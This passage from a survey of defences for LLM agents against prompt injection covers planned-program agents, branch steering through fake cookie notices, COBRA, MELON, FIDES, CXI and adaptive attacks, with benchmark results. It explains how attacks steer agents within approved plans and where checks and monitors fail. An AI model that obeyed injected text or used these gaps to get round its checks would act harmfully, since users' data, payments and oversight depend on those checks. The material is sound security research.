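Chow and colleagues divide web tasks into three groups. Some need only a fixed program, such as one that sorts headphones by rating and adds the best pair under $200 to a basket. Others also need a model to interpret text while the program runs, for example to summarise reviews, but the steps stay the same. In the third group, the user wants the agent to follow instructions in something it reads. An agent told to open an email from the user's boss and do whatever it says cannot plan the work before reading the email.

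A small change in the request can move a task from one group to another. Willison's 2023 article begins with a user who asks an assistant to add the action items from Julia's latest email to a to-do list. A planner can handle this, because each item is text to copy into a list. If the user instead asked the assistant to carry out the items, the choice of tools would depend on Julia's email.

Piet and colleagues examined the tasks in WebArena and found none in the third group. By their count, a fixed program could complete 81% of the tasks, and the rest needed a model only to interpret text. Both figures assume that every website has a complete set of named operations. WebArena's tasks may also be tidier than the requests people make of a personal assistant, since a benchmark needs results that are easy to check.

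Even a task with a clear goal can need a step that nobody foresaw. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw with CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. In some, only the result of one tool call showed that another was needed. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued without accounting for the change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agent that answers questions from a database. If the model never sees the results of its query, it can't tell whether they answer the question.

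Extra branches, such as CaMeL-NOVA's fallbacks, can cover some of these cases, but only those predicted when the plan is written. Foerster and colleagues see tasks whose steps appear in untrusted data as a fundamental limit of the approach. Piet and colleagues would still let an agent choose its actions as it goes when a task requires it. For the email from the boss, a model with access to tools would then read the message, and anyone who can forge or alter it could try to direct the agent.

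## Attacks that stay within the approved plan

A plan written in advance prevents an attacker from adding steps, but the agent still has to choose among the steps in the plan. In an average CaMeL-NOVA plan, about 24 of roughly 40 branches depend on the quarantined model's output. An attacker who can put content on the screen can therefore try to influence which branch the agent takes.

### Branch steering

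In branch steering, as Foerster and colleagues define it, the attacker puts false evidence where the quarantined model will see it. The model gives a wrong answer, which makes the program follow a branch that suits the attacker. The planner wrote that branch for a situation that hasn't arisen.

Their main example is the cookie notice. Many websites cover the page with one, so a careful planner includes a branch that finds the notice and clicks to dismiss it. If an advertisement on the page looks like a cookie notice, the quarantined model may mistake it for one and return its position. The program clicks there, and the browser opens a site that the attacker controls. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't prevent this attack, because the advertisement contains no instruction to the agent.

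Agents that call named tools have a similar weakness. Choi and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the strongest agent defences, while false data made to look trustworthy succeeded up to 50% of the time.

The harm branch steering can do depends on what the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues point out that one wrong answer about a routine element is enough to send the agent to the wrong site or make its task fail. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a user who has asked for one and at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient and one about the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something and sends something. Foerster and colleagues consider such plans uncommon, which seems optimistic for office work, where people often ask an assistant to find a document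 and send it to somebody.

### How far it resembles control-flow bending

In control-flow bending, an attacker who has corrupted a program's memory keeps every jump within the control-flow graph. Branch steering likewise uses only steps that the plan permits, so comparing the steps with the plan cannot reveal the attack. Branch steering is closest to what Carlini and colleagues call a data-only attack, in which the whole sequence of instructions could also have occurred in a run without an attack. For example, an agent that clicks on a false cookie notice takes the same steps as it would with a real one.

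The causes differ, though, because branch steering doesn't need a bug and leaves the agent's memory intact. The quarantined model receives the right screen and the interpreter stores its answer in the right variable, but the answer is wrong because the model misread the screen. A person might misread the same advertisement, and no rule for recognising a false cookie notice is as simple as the length check that stops an overflow.

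### Checking the answer twice

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch wrong answers with redundancy, an idea from fault-tolerant computing. Several independent components do the same job, and a disagreement between them signals a fault.

In the first check, another model compares the quarantined model's answer with the browser's record of the page's structure, which may show, for example, that a supposed cookie notice is inside an advertisement. In the second, an independent model, usually from a different company, judges whether the answer fits the screenshot and the original request. The agent stops if either check finds a problem.

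The researchers tested the checks on ten runs of the cookie attack and on 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each task.

| | Comparison with the page's structure | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

These figures don't show which check is better, because the second one faced a more advanced version of the attack. The samples are also small. Even so, both checks missed many attacks and interrupted a fair amount of legitimate work. In all but one of the false alarms, the check mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one. The researchers had told the checking models to look specifically for false notices in advertisements. A broader instruction would cover more kinds of attack, but they found it made the agent considerably less useful.

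A different attack, using a subtly altered image, got past both checks in a demonstration on one web page, even though the researchers had set them to tolerate many false alarms. The checks also add a lot of computation. Adding the second-model check raised CaMeL-NOVA's token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

Both checks rely on another model to interpret a page that the attacker has partly written, so they can fail in the same way as the model they are checking. Searching the page for something narrower sometimes helped more than these checks. The simpler version of the cookie attack failed against some plans because they searched only for buttons, which the attacker could not create in that type of advertisement.

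### Two meanings of data-flow integrity

The term data-flow integrity comes from work on compiled programs. Castro, Costa and Harris (2006), in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, proposed it to stop attacks that CFI misses because they change only data. Before the program runs, an analysis lists the instructions that may have written each value the program reads. As the program runs, it records which instruction last wrote to each memory location, and before each read it checks that this instruction is on the list for that value.

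In their example, a server has a variable that records whether a visitor has logged in, and only two lines of the program should set it. An attacker changes the variable by overflowing the buffer for incoming messages. The program stops when it next reads the variable, because neither of those two lines was the last to write to it. This protection slowed processor-heavy benchmarks by 44% to 103% on average, depending on the version, compared with 16% for the original CFI.

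The same check would not stop branch steering, because the wrong answer about a cookie notice comes from the quarantined model, which the plan assigned to answer that question. An agent needs a rule about what influenced the answer as well as one about which component wrote it.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, therefore use "data-flow integrity" differently, to mean that untrusted data cannot decide which approved branch runs or fill security-critical parameters, such as the amount of a payment. This complements CFI, which fixes the set of available branches. The term isn't settled, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses it for a rule that keeps sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations.

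Labelling each value with its source provides this property only if the labels also account for branches. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a computer-checked model of agents to show that labels which follow data but not control flow are insufficient when a plan branches on an untrusted answer. If each branch uses only values that the planner wrote, every value carries a trusted label even when the attacker chose the branch. Garby and colleagues describe a related exception in FIDES, which hides untrusted values from its planner but can let through values with few possible options, such as yes or no, on the grounds that they carry limited influence. A single yes is still enough to select a branch, though FIDES's designers left this exception off in their own tests.

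### How COBRA limits each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues' definition, taken literally, would rule out many useful plans. For example, an agent asked to buy something only if it costs $50 or less has to base its decision on the price on the shop's page. Their defence, COBRA, allows plans to branch this way but limits what the agent can do on each branch.

COBRA sets these limits before the agent sees any untrusted content. The planner writes a program with branches, as in CaMeL-NOVA. Conventional code then lists the branches, the variables they depend on and any destinations named in the program. In a second pass, the planner specifies which websites, operations and values each branch and action may use. It works only from the user's request, the program, and descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.

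If the request omits a security-critical value and gives no source for it, COBRA asks the user for it at this stage. It doesn't ask such questions once the program is running, so an attacker's text can't trigger one.

When the program reaches the branch about the price, the quarantined model has to return a number or report that it can't see one. If it returns $40, the interpreter compares that with $50 and selects the branch for buying. A central component, the hub, then writes the $40 into that branch's limits, so the price field of a purchase request may contain only that amount. The limits of any outer branches still apply, and the new permissions end when the program leaves the branch. Before each action, the hub also checks any value the quarantined model has supplied for that action.

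Two proxies make the last check by inspecting what the agent sends to the outside world. One inspects web requests, and the other inspects tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. If a misleading page made the quarantined model report $40 when the real price was $80, the program would still take the buying branch. But the purchase request would contain $80, and the proxy would block it.

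CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks because a click's effect depends on the page. But the resulting web request specifies the site, the operation and often the relevant values, so ordinary software can compare it with the plan.

The planner still writes the limits, and it can make mistakes. The hub and proxies enforce whatever limits it writes, so a limit that is too loose lets an attack through, and one that is too strict blocks the user's own task.

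### STEER-Bench

Zingrillo and colleagues built the STEER-Bench benchmark to test COBRA. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, with 199 attack cases and 138 harmless ones. The web pages use four layouts, so the results depend less on any one design. An attack counts as successful if it produces a web request or tool call that the task does not allow.

The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent, which chooses each action after looking at the screen. They succeeded 89.5% of the time against a dual-model agent without COBRA's limits, and never against COBRA. COBRA wrongly blocked four of the 138 harmless cases and so kept 97% of the dual-model agent's ability to complete tasks when there is no attack. In all four, limits in nested branches combined to forbid a legitimate action.

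STEER-Bench concentrates on the branches and parameters that a dual-model design leaves open, so the 89.5% doesn't mean that a dual-model agent fails against most prompt injections.

The researchers also ran every attack with the relevant part of COBRA switched off. In four groups of cases, all the attacks then succeeded. In the other groups, 55% to 80% succeeded, and another check or the model's own refusal stopped the rest. These results show that each part of COBRA stops attacks that would otherwise succeed. However, the same team designed the defence and the attacks, so the 0% attack success rate is weaker evidence about attacks they did not think of.

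### When a permitted click has a forbidden effect

Nine of the attack cases are labelled CFI because they test whether an attacker can make the agent depart from its plan. A dual-model agent failed most of them, although it should resist such attacks because its interpreter runs only steps that the planner wrote. The same agent stopped all 51 prompt injections from OS-Harm, a separate benchmark for agents that operate a computer.

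Zingrillo and colleagues don't explain this contrast directly, but their scoring of attacks suggests a reason. The interpreter enforces the plan at the level of screen actions, while STEER-Bench scores the resulting requests and tool calls. Suppose the plan is to click "reply", but the quarantined model returns the position of "delete". The interpreter carries out the click as planned, but the website receives a deletion request that the plan didn't include.

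A click that can land anywhere on the screen is like a computed jump with a very large set of permitted destinations. Foerster and colleagues say their design makes actions absent from the plan structurally impossible. That is true of the clicks and keystrokes themselves, but not of every effect a click can have. COBRA also checks the request, which makes the guarantee more specific.

### Knowing what a request does

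The web proxy needs a description of the site's operations to distinguish a reply from a deletion. COBRA uses a sitemap, which lists each operation with the form and fields of its request. Without a sitemap, the proxy can only keep the agent on the permitted websites.

COBRA's results on WASP, a benchmark of 21 attacks on web agents, depended heavily on sitemaps. Without them, COBRA blocked the five attacks that contacted another website, but all 14 that misused the site required for the user's task succeeded. In one of these 14, the user wanted to comment on an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, but the agent tried to add an access key to a project. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. The remaining two produced a permitted request that differed only in the meaning of its text, which the proxy does not check.

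Few websites publish such sitemaps, and some may not want to, because they earn advertising money from human visitors. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool called MESA that explores a site and drafts a sitemap for it. Its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. A person has to review these drafts, and COBRA requires the user to reapprove a sitemap whenever it changes. The planner relies on the approved descriptions, so a mistake in one can weaken the limits that COBRA enforces.

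### Effects that the proxies cannot see

A shop's checkout request may contain item numbers but no total. COBRA then has to read the total from the screen, and the quarantined model might return a price from an advertisement instead. The proxy has nothing to compare the model's answer with, so branch steering remains possible.

Tools can also have effects that don't appear in the request. MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through malicious tool descriptions, has 1,223 cases. In 1,210 of them, the attack changed which tool the agent called or what it sent, and COBRA blocked every one. In the other 13, the agent sent the call it was supposed to send, but the server did something harmful with it, which COBRA cannot detect.

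Other actions bypass the proxies. An email program may send messages over its own protocol, and a desktop application can write straight to the disk. Of the 51 OS-Harm attacks, 30 used routes that the web proxy does not inspect. COBRA still stopped them because its plan did not include the steps they needed, but its proxies would not have caught a planned step with a harmful effect.

Only nine of the 17 attacks in MCPSecBench, another set of attacks on tools, fall within COBRA's threat model, and COBRA blocked all nine. Several of the others exploit bugs in the software that connects agents to tools. Like CFI, COBRA depends on the mechanism that enforces the limits working correctly.

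### Usefulness on ordinary tasks

The 97% figure from STEER-Bench compares COBRA with an agent that already had to plan without seeing the screen. Zingrillo and colleagues also compared COBRA with standard agents on 361 desktop and web tasks from the OSWorld-MCP benchmark, giving both kinds of agent up to five attempts at each task.

| Model | Standard agent | COBRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
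| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

COBRA did better in the first row because it added a much stronger planner to a small model. When one model did both jobs, COBRA completed about a quarter fewer tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and about 40% fewer with Kimi K2.5. The researchers attribute these drops mainly to the difficulty of predicting what the screen will show. Writing the limits increased token use by about 9% with GPT-5 and UI-TARS.

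They recovered some of the loss by having the planner write five different plans and merge them into one program before seeing the screen. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361. The merged program has more routes, and COBRA attaches limits to all of them.

### An attacker who knows the plan

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the plan COBRA has committed to. Zingrillo and colleagues' attacker is therefore weaker than the one in the original CFI work, who may know the whole control-flow graph.

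COBRA's checks do not depend on secrecy. A proxy that allows only $40 in a price field will reject $80 even if the attacker knows the limit. But an attacker who knew the plan could look for a branch with loose limits, or for a value that never appears in a request, and tailor a page to exploit it. Foerster and colleagues found that planners often handle routine situations in similar ways, so an attacker may be able to guess parts of a plan without seeing it. The 0% result on STEER-Bench does not show how well COBRA's limits would withstand such a search.

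## Checking each action outside the model

CaMeL and COBRA need a planner to foresee an agent's steps before the agent reads anything, which isn't possible for some tasks. Other defences let the model choose each step after seeing the last result, and check the proposed action just before it runs. The check is only as reliable as the reference it compares the action with, so an attacker's text must not be able to change that reference. In compiled programs, a shadow stack provides such a reference. For agents, researchers first tried using a second run of a language model, and then labels and permissions held by ordinary software.

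### A second model as the reference

*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites the shadow stack as its inspiration. The system defends against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. It sends each prompt to two models at once. The target model starts writing an answer, which the software holds back while the shadow model checks the prompt for anything harmful. If the shadow model replies "No", the software releases the answer. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part.

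With GPT-4 in both roles, the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak fell from 32% to 5%. The share of harmless prompts that got an answer fell only from 97.3% to 94.6%, usually with no extra delay. But GPT-4 as the shadow model still let through 27% of the prompts from one indirect method. GPT-3.5, given the same instruction, let through 96% of the prompts from another method, more than the 90% that succeeded against GPT-3.5 with no defence.

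Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *MELON* that once an indirect prompt injection has taken over an agent, the agent's next action depends mostly on the text its tools returned and hardly at all on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the model twice on the same tool results, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one, such as to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's appointments, and one calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. If both runs propose emailing the stranger, the user's request can't be the reason, and MELON stops the agent before it sends the email.

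Two runs may word the same tool call differently, so MELON turns each call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. It raises an alarm if

similarity(c, h) > 0.8

for a call *c* in the normal run and any call *h* that the masked run has made so far. It keeps the earlier calls because the masked run has no user task to finish and often reaches the attacker's task sooner.

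On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%, and the rate for the most effective of four attacks from 51% to 1%. It roughly doubled the cost of model calls. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks with MELON and 80% without it. MELON raised nine false alarms on the 97 tasks, all where the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests are real security risks, which is fair, but they are also the tasks that a fixed plan can't handle.

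They also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as a recommendation to buy an expensive product, so MELON had no tool call to compare. In another ten, the masked run repeated a lookup whose result the normal run already had, so the two runs' calls no longer matched.

MELON's full title calls the defence "provable". This refers to a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If attacks produce an average score of μ, above an alarm threshold of θ, the probability of missing one is at most

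exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 neutral requests, the bound on the chance of a miss is about 0.03%. This bound holds only if μ is above the threshold θ for the attack in question. If an attacker finds text that brings μ below θ, adding more neutral requests makes a miss more certain.

A shadow stack is a much stronger reference than a second model. It holds the correct return address, saved before the attacker's input could change it, so the check can require an exact match. SelfDefend and MELON create their reference after the attack has arrived, by giving the attacker's text to a model. They have no correct value to compare with, so SelfDefend relies on a judgement and MELON on a similarity score, and an attacker can try to influence either.

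### FIDES and information-flow labels

Information-flow control avoids this problem by checking where data came from instead of judging its content. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft present FIDES, a system that keeps two labels for every piece of data. One label records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other records who may read it. Ordinary software stores the labels outside the model, as it does CaMeL's capabilities, so text in an email can't change the email's label.

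When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from two documents is readable only by people who could read both.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

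{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex first. If Priya had copied Marco in on the figures, both Alex and Marco would be allowed to read the reply, and the agent could send it without asking.

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context window, because FIDES has no precise way to tell which parts influenced it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues built their policies from two rules:

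1. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to the action is trusted.
2. The agent may send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

Narisetty and colleagues trace the first rule to Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a process that has read low-integrity data may no longer modify high-integrity data. The second rule limits what a message can reveal, but it doesn't stop an injection from causing a message to be sent.

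### Keeping the agent's context trusted

In an ordinary agent, the first rule would block most useful work, because one untrusted email would taint the context for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore uses variables and a quarantined model, as in the dual-model pattern, but hides data from the planner only when the data would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner chooses one step at a time and can open a variable if it needs to. Opening one taints the context, and the software then blocks any later call that requires a trusted context.

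Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. FIDES can do this in five steps:

1. It fetches the emails and stores them in variables.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no as an answer.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
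5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

Strictly, the answer in the third step is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for short answers, and that exception makes branch steering possible.

The formal guarantee covers only data the agent passes on directly. If an agent posts a public notice only when a confidential report is negative, posting the notice reveals something about the report, however the notice is worded. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover such cases, but it would largely forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

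### How well FIDES worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open variables and continue. Adding policy checks reduced both counts to zero. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
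| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The checks alone stopped the attacks, and hiding data in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse on travel because the policies already allowed most of those tools in an untrusted context, so the variables mainly gave GPT-4o more chances to make mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

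Many of the other failures were by design. The researchers counted 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as depending on what the agent reads, such as a file of instructions to follow. If the planner opens such a file, the policy blocks the payment the user wanted.

Two choices by Costa and colleagues make the zero less impressive than it looks. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's injections used it, so they knew where the attacks would be when they drew up the labels. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful. It was plainly right to exclude some of these, such as calls that the policy had blocked. Others only changed the agent's text output, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent.

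The labels can also mark data as trusted when an attacker could have chosen it. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner classified a transaction as suspicious from its size alone, without opening the untrusted description, so the context still counted as trusted when it changed the password. The rules allowed this because the amount was labelled trusted, even though the person who makes a transfer usually chooses the amount.

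### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. Someone files a report containing an instruction to post the contents of a secrets file as a comment. FIDES labels the report as untrusted and public. If the model obeys and reads the file, FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it, because the file's contents are private and the tool for posting comments accepts only public data. An attempt to overwrite a file in the repository would also fail, because the tool for writing files cannot run in an untrusted context.

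The release has important limitations. If the developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats it as trusted and public, so the omission weakens the protection without causing an error. Once an untrusted item enters the context, the software treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the item. Approval requests give users limited information about why the software blocked a call.

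Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support to GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's server now labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is a sensible default, but an attacker's text would count as trusted if one of the user's colleagues copied it into a private repository. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed left it unclear how to assign these initial labels, on which all the later checks depend.

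### Separate authority for each part of an action

A single label for the whole context is a crude way to judge a tool call, because one call can contain both values that an outsider may supply and values that an outsider must not influence. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) proposes checking each part of an action separately. Its system, CXI, assumes that the model may propose any action and checks each proposal just before it takes effect.

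Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build, meaning that the project's code no longer compiles or passes its tests. The agent needs to read the build log to find the faulty file, but outsiders can influence the log because it includes output from code they have submitted. If the log contains the word "approved", that must not count as permission to change the file. A format check wouldn't help, since "approved" is a valid entry for an approval field. CXI divides the action as follows.

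| Part of the action | What authorises it |
| --- | --- |
| Which tool to use | The developer's policy and a trusted list of tools |
| Which file to change | A path from the log, once trusted code has checked it |
| The change itself | A check of its exact effect on the repository |
| Whether someone has approved it | A trusted approval record |
| Whether to act at all, or to retry | A single-use permission for this action |
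| A comment that quotes the log | Any text, provided that nothing treats it as an instruction |

Before using a path from the log, trusted code converts it to a standard form and checks that it is inside the repository and allowed by the policy. It then issues what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release, which is valid only for the file field, so the path can't be reused to choose a command or a package to install.

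The authorisation covers the effect of the change rather than the text of the patch. It specifies the repository version, the files involved and their contents before and after. Applying the same patch to a different version would therefore require a new authorisation. The permission works only once, so text in the log cannot make the agent repeat an authorised action.

These checks would be much weaker if an attacker could combine an approval for one action with a file name from another. CXI therefore records everything about the proposed action in a manifest, *m*, and requires each authorisation to match it:

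Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

The software runs an action only if its protected fields, its effects and the decision to take it are all authorised for that same action. Any change after the checks alters the manifest's digital fingerprint, so the action fails.

CXI also has to account for why the model chose a value. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but the model may have picked it because of something in the log. For models with public weights, the software generates each protected field separately and can block attention from that field to the log. The inseparability theorem exempts this kind of hard mask. The log can still influence the field through text the model generated after reading the log, so stricter versions block attention to that text too. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that this makes the field completely independent of the log. For models available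 only through a company's interface, one model call reads the log and extracts facts, and a separate call that never sees the log fills in the protected fields.

### Testing CXI

In 400 test runs on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no cases where an unauthorised field, effect or invocation reached a tool. The agent completed the task safely in 231 runs. Of the other 169 runs, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because the effect had no authorisation. In the remaining 35, the agent carried out an authorised change that didn't solve the problem.

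There were also no escapes among the actions that CXI admitted in 720 runs on AgentDojo. The agent completed 199 of these runs safely, but the 720 runs covered six experimental conditions, so 199 out of 720 isn't a completion rate for CXI alone.

The models did propose actions that CXI had to stop. In a separate test where they chose between an authorised and an unauthorised action, models with public weights chose the unauthorised one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and commercial models in 85 of 400. Versions of CXI without some of the checks stopped between 8 and 12 of 20 prepared attacks, while the full version stopped all 20. Santos-Grueiro designed these cases, so they show that each check has a purpose but not how well CXI would stop an outside attacker.

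CXI ensures that the executed change is the one the checking code authorised, assuming that the machine running CXI is secure and that every route to a consequential action goes through the check. It doesn't check whether the change is desirable. A patch that adds a subtle flaw to a permitted file could pass, just as a compiled program can do harm without leaving its control-flow graph. By design, the claim also doesn't cover the quality of the agent's work, the completeness of the checks on effects, what happens inside a commercial model, or whether an outside service carries out a request exactly once.

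Somebody also has to write the policies. The study's policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and the checking code needed 141 tests. An audit initially found 18 problems, including fields that accepted approval in ordinary prose and unclassified effects. FIDES needs similar work for each new server an agent connects to. According to Microsoft, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy.

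### Counting the confirmations

When a check blocks a legitimate action, the agent can ask the user to approve it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies compared defended and undefended agents unfairly. Those studies counted a defended agent as failing if it needed any approval, but let the undefended agent take any action without approval. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most consequential actions because they cannot reliably identify which ones are safe.

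Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose two measures of autonomy. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across all the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. For *n* tasks, where vᵢ is the number of approvals needed for task *i*,

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 covers tasks the agent completes by itself, and TCR@∞ is the usual completion rate, with unlimited approvals. The results are for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo.

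| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

FIDES doesn't tell its planner about the policies, and the planner sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily, which leads to blocked calls later. Prudentia, the researchers' own extension of FIDES, tells the planner about the labels and policies and requires it to justify opening a variable. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

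Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten tool calls. That one decision matters more than any single approval, because everything in an endorsed email becomes trusted. If the user overlooks an instruction buried in the email, it gets the same authority as the to-do items.

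On the WASP browser tests, Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack, while an ordinary agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task on average. The legitimate tasks only involved posting a comment or voting for a post, so the planner never had to open anything untrusted.

Both measures count how often an agent interrupts its user, not how well the user responds. The researchers assumed that people would approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. They acknowledge that users may approve requests out of habit. Fewer requests should reduce that risk, but the study didn't test this on real users. The first measure also ignores approvals on failed tasks, so an agent can improve its total by failing the tasks that need the most approvals.

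### Attackers who adapt to the check

Nearly all the evidence for checks outside the model comes from attacks written without a particular defence in mind. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the same was true of defences inside the model, until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve such defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call's name and parameters against a list of rules. Ordinary code does the checking, but the adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes the rules and can update them as the agent works.

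They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, both as the agent and to write the rules, and ran part of AgentDojo three times. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

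The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall, possibly because wording meant to influence the rule-writing model worked less well on the agent. The result may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the agent ignored those injections even without Progent. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to about 26%, and the agent needed around 15 times as many model calls per task.

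A fixed rule should hold up better than a model's judgement when an attacker keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Repeated attempts don't help against a check that depends only on labels the attacker can't change, just as they don't help against CFI. Progent has this protection only in part, because a model can change its rules.

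A single hand-written attack on a small model isn't conclusive. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try attacks optimised with access to the model's weights and didn't test FIDES or CaMeL. They also left for future work an attack that achieves its goal using only tool calls the rules allow.
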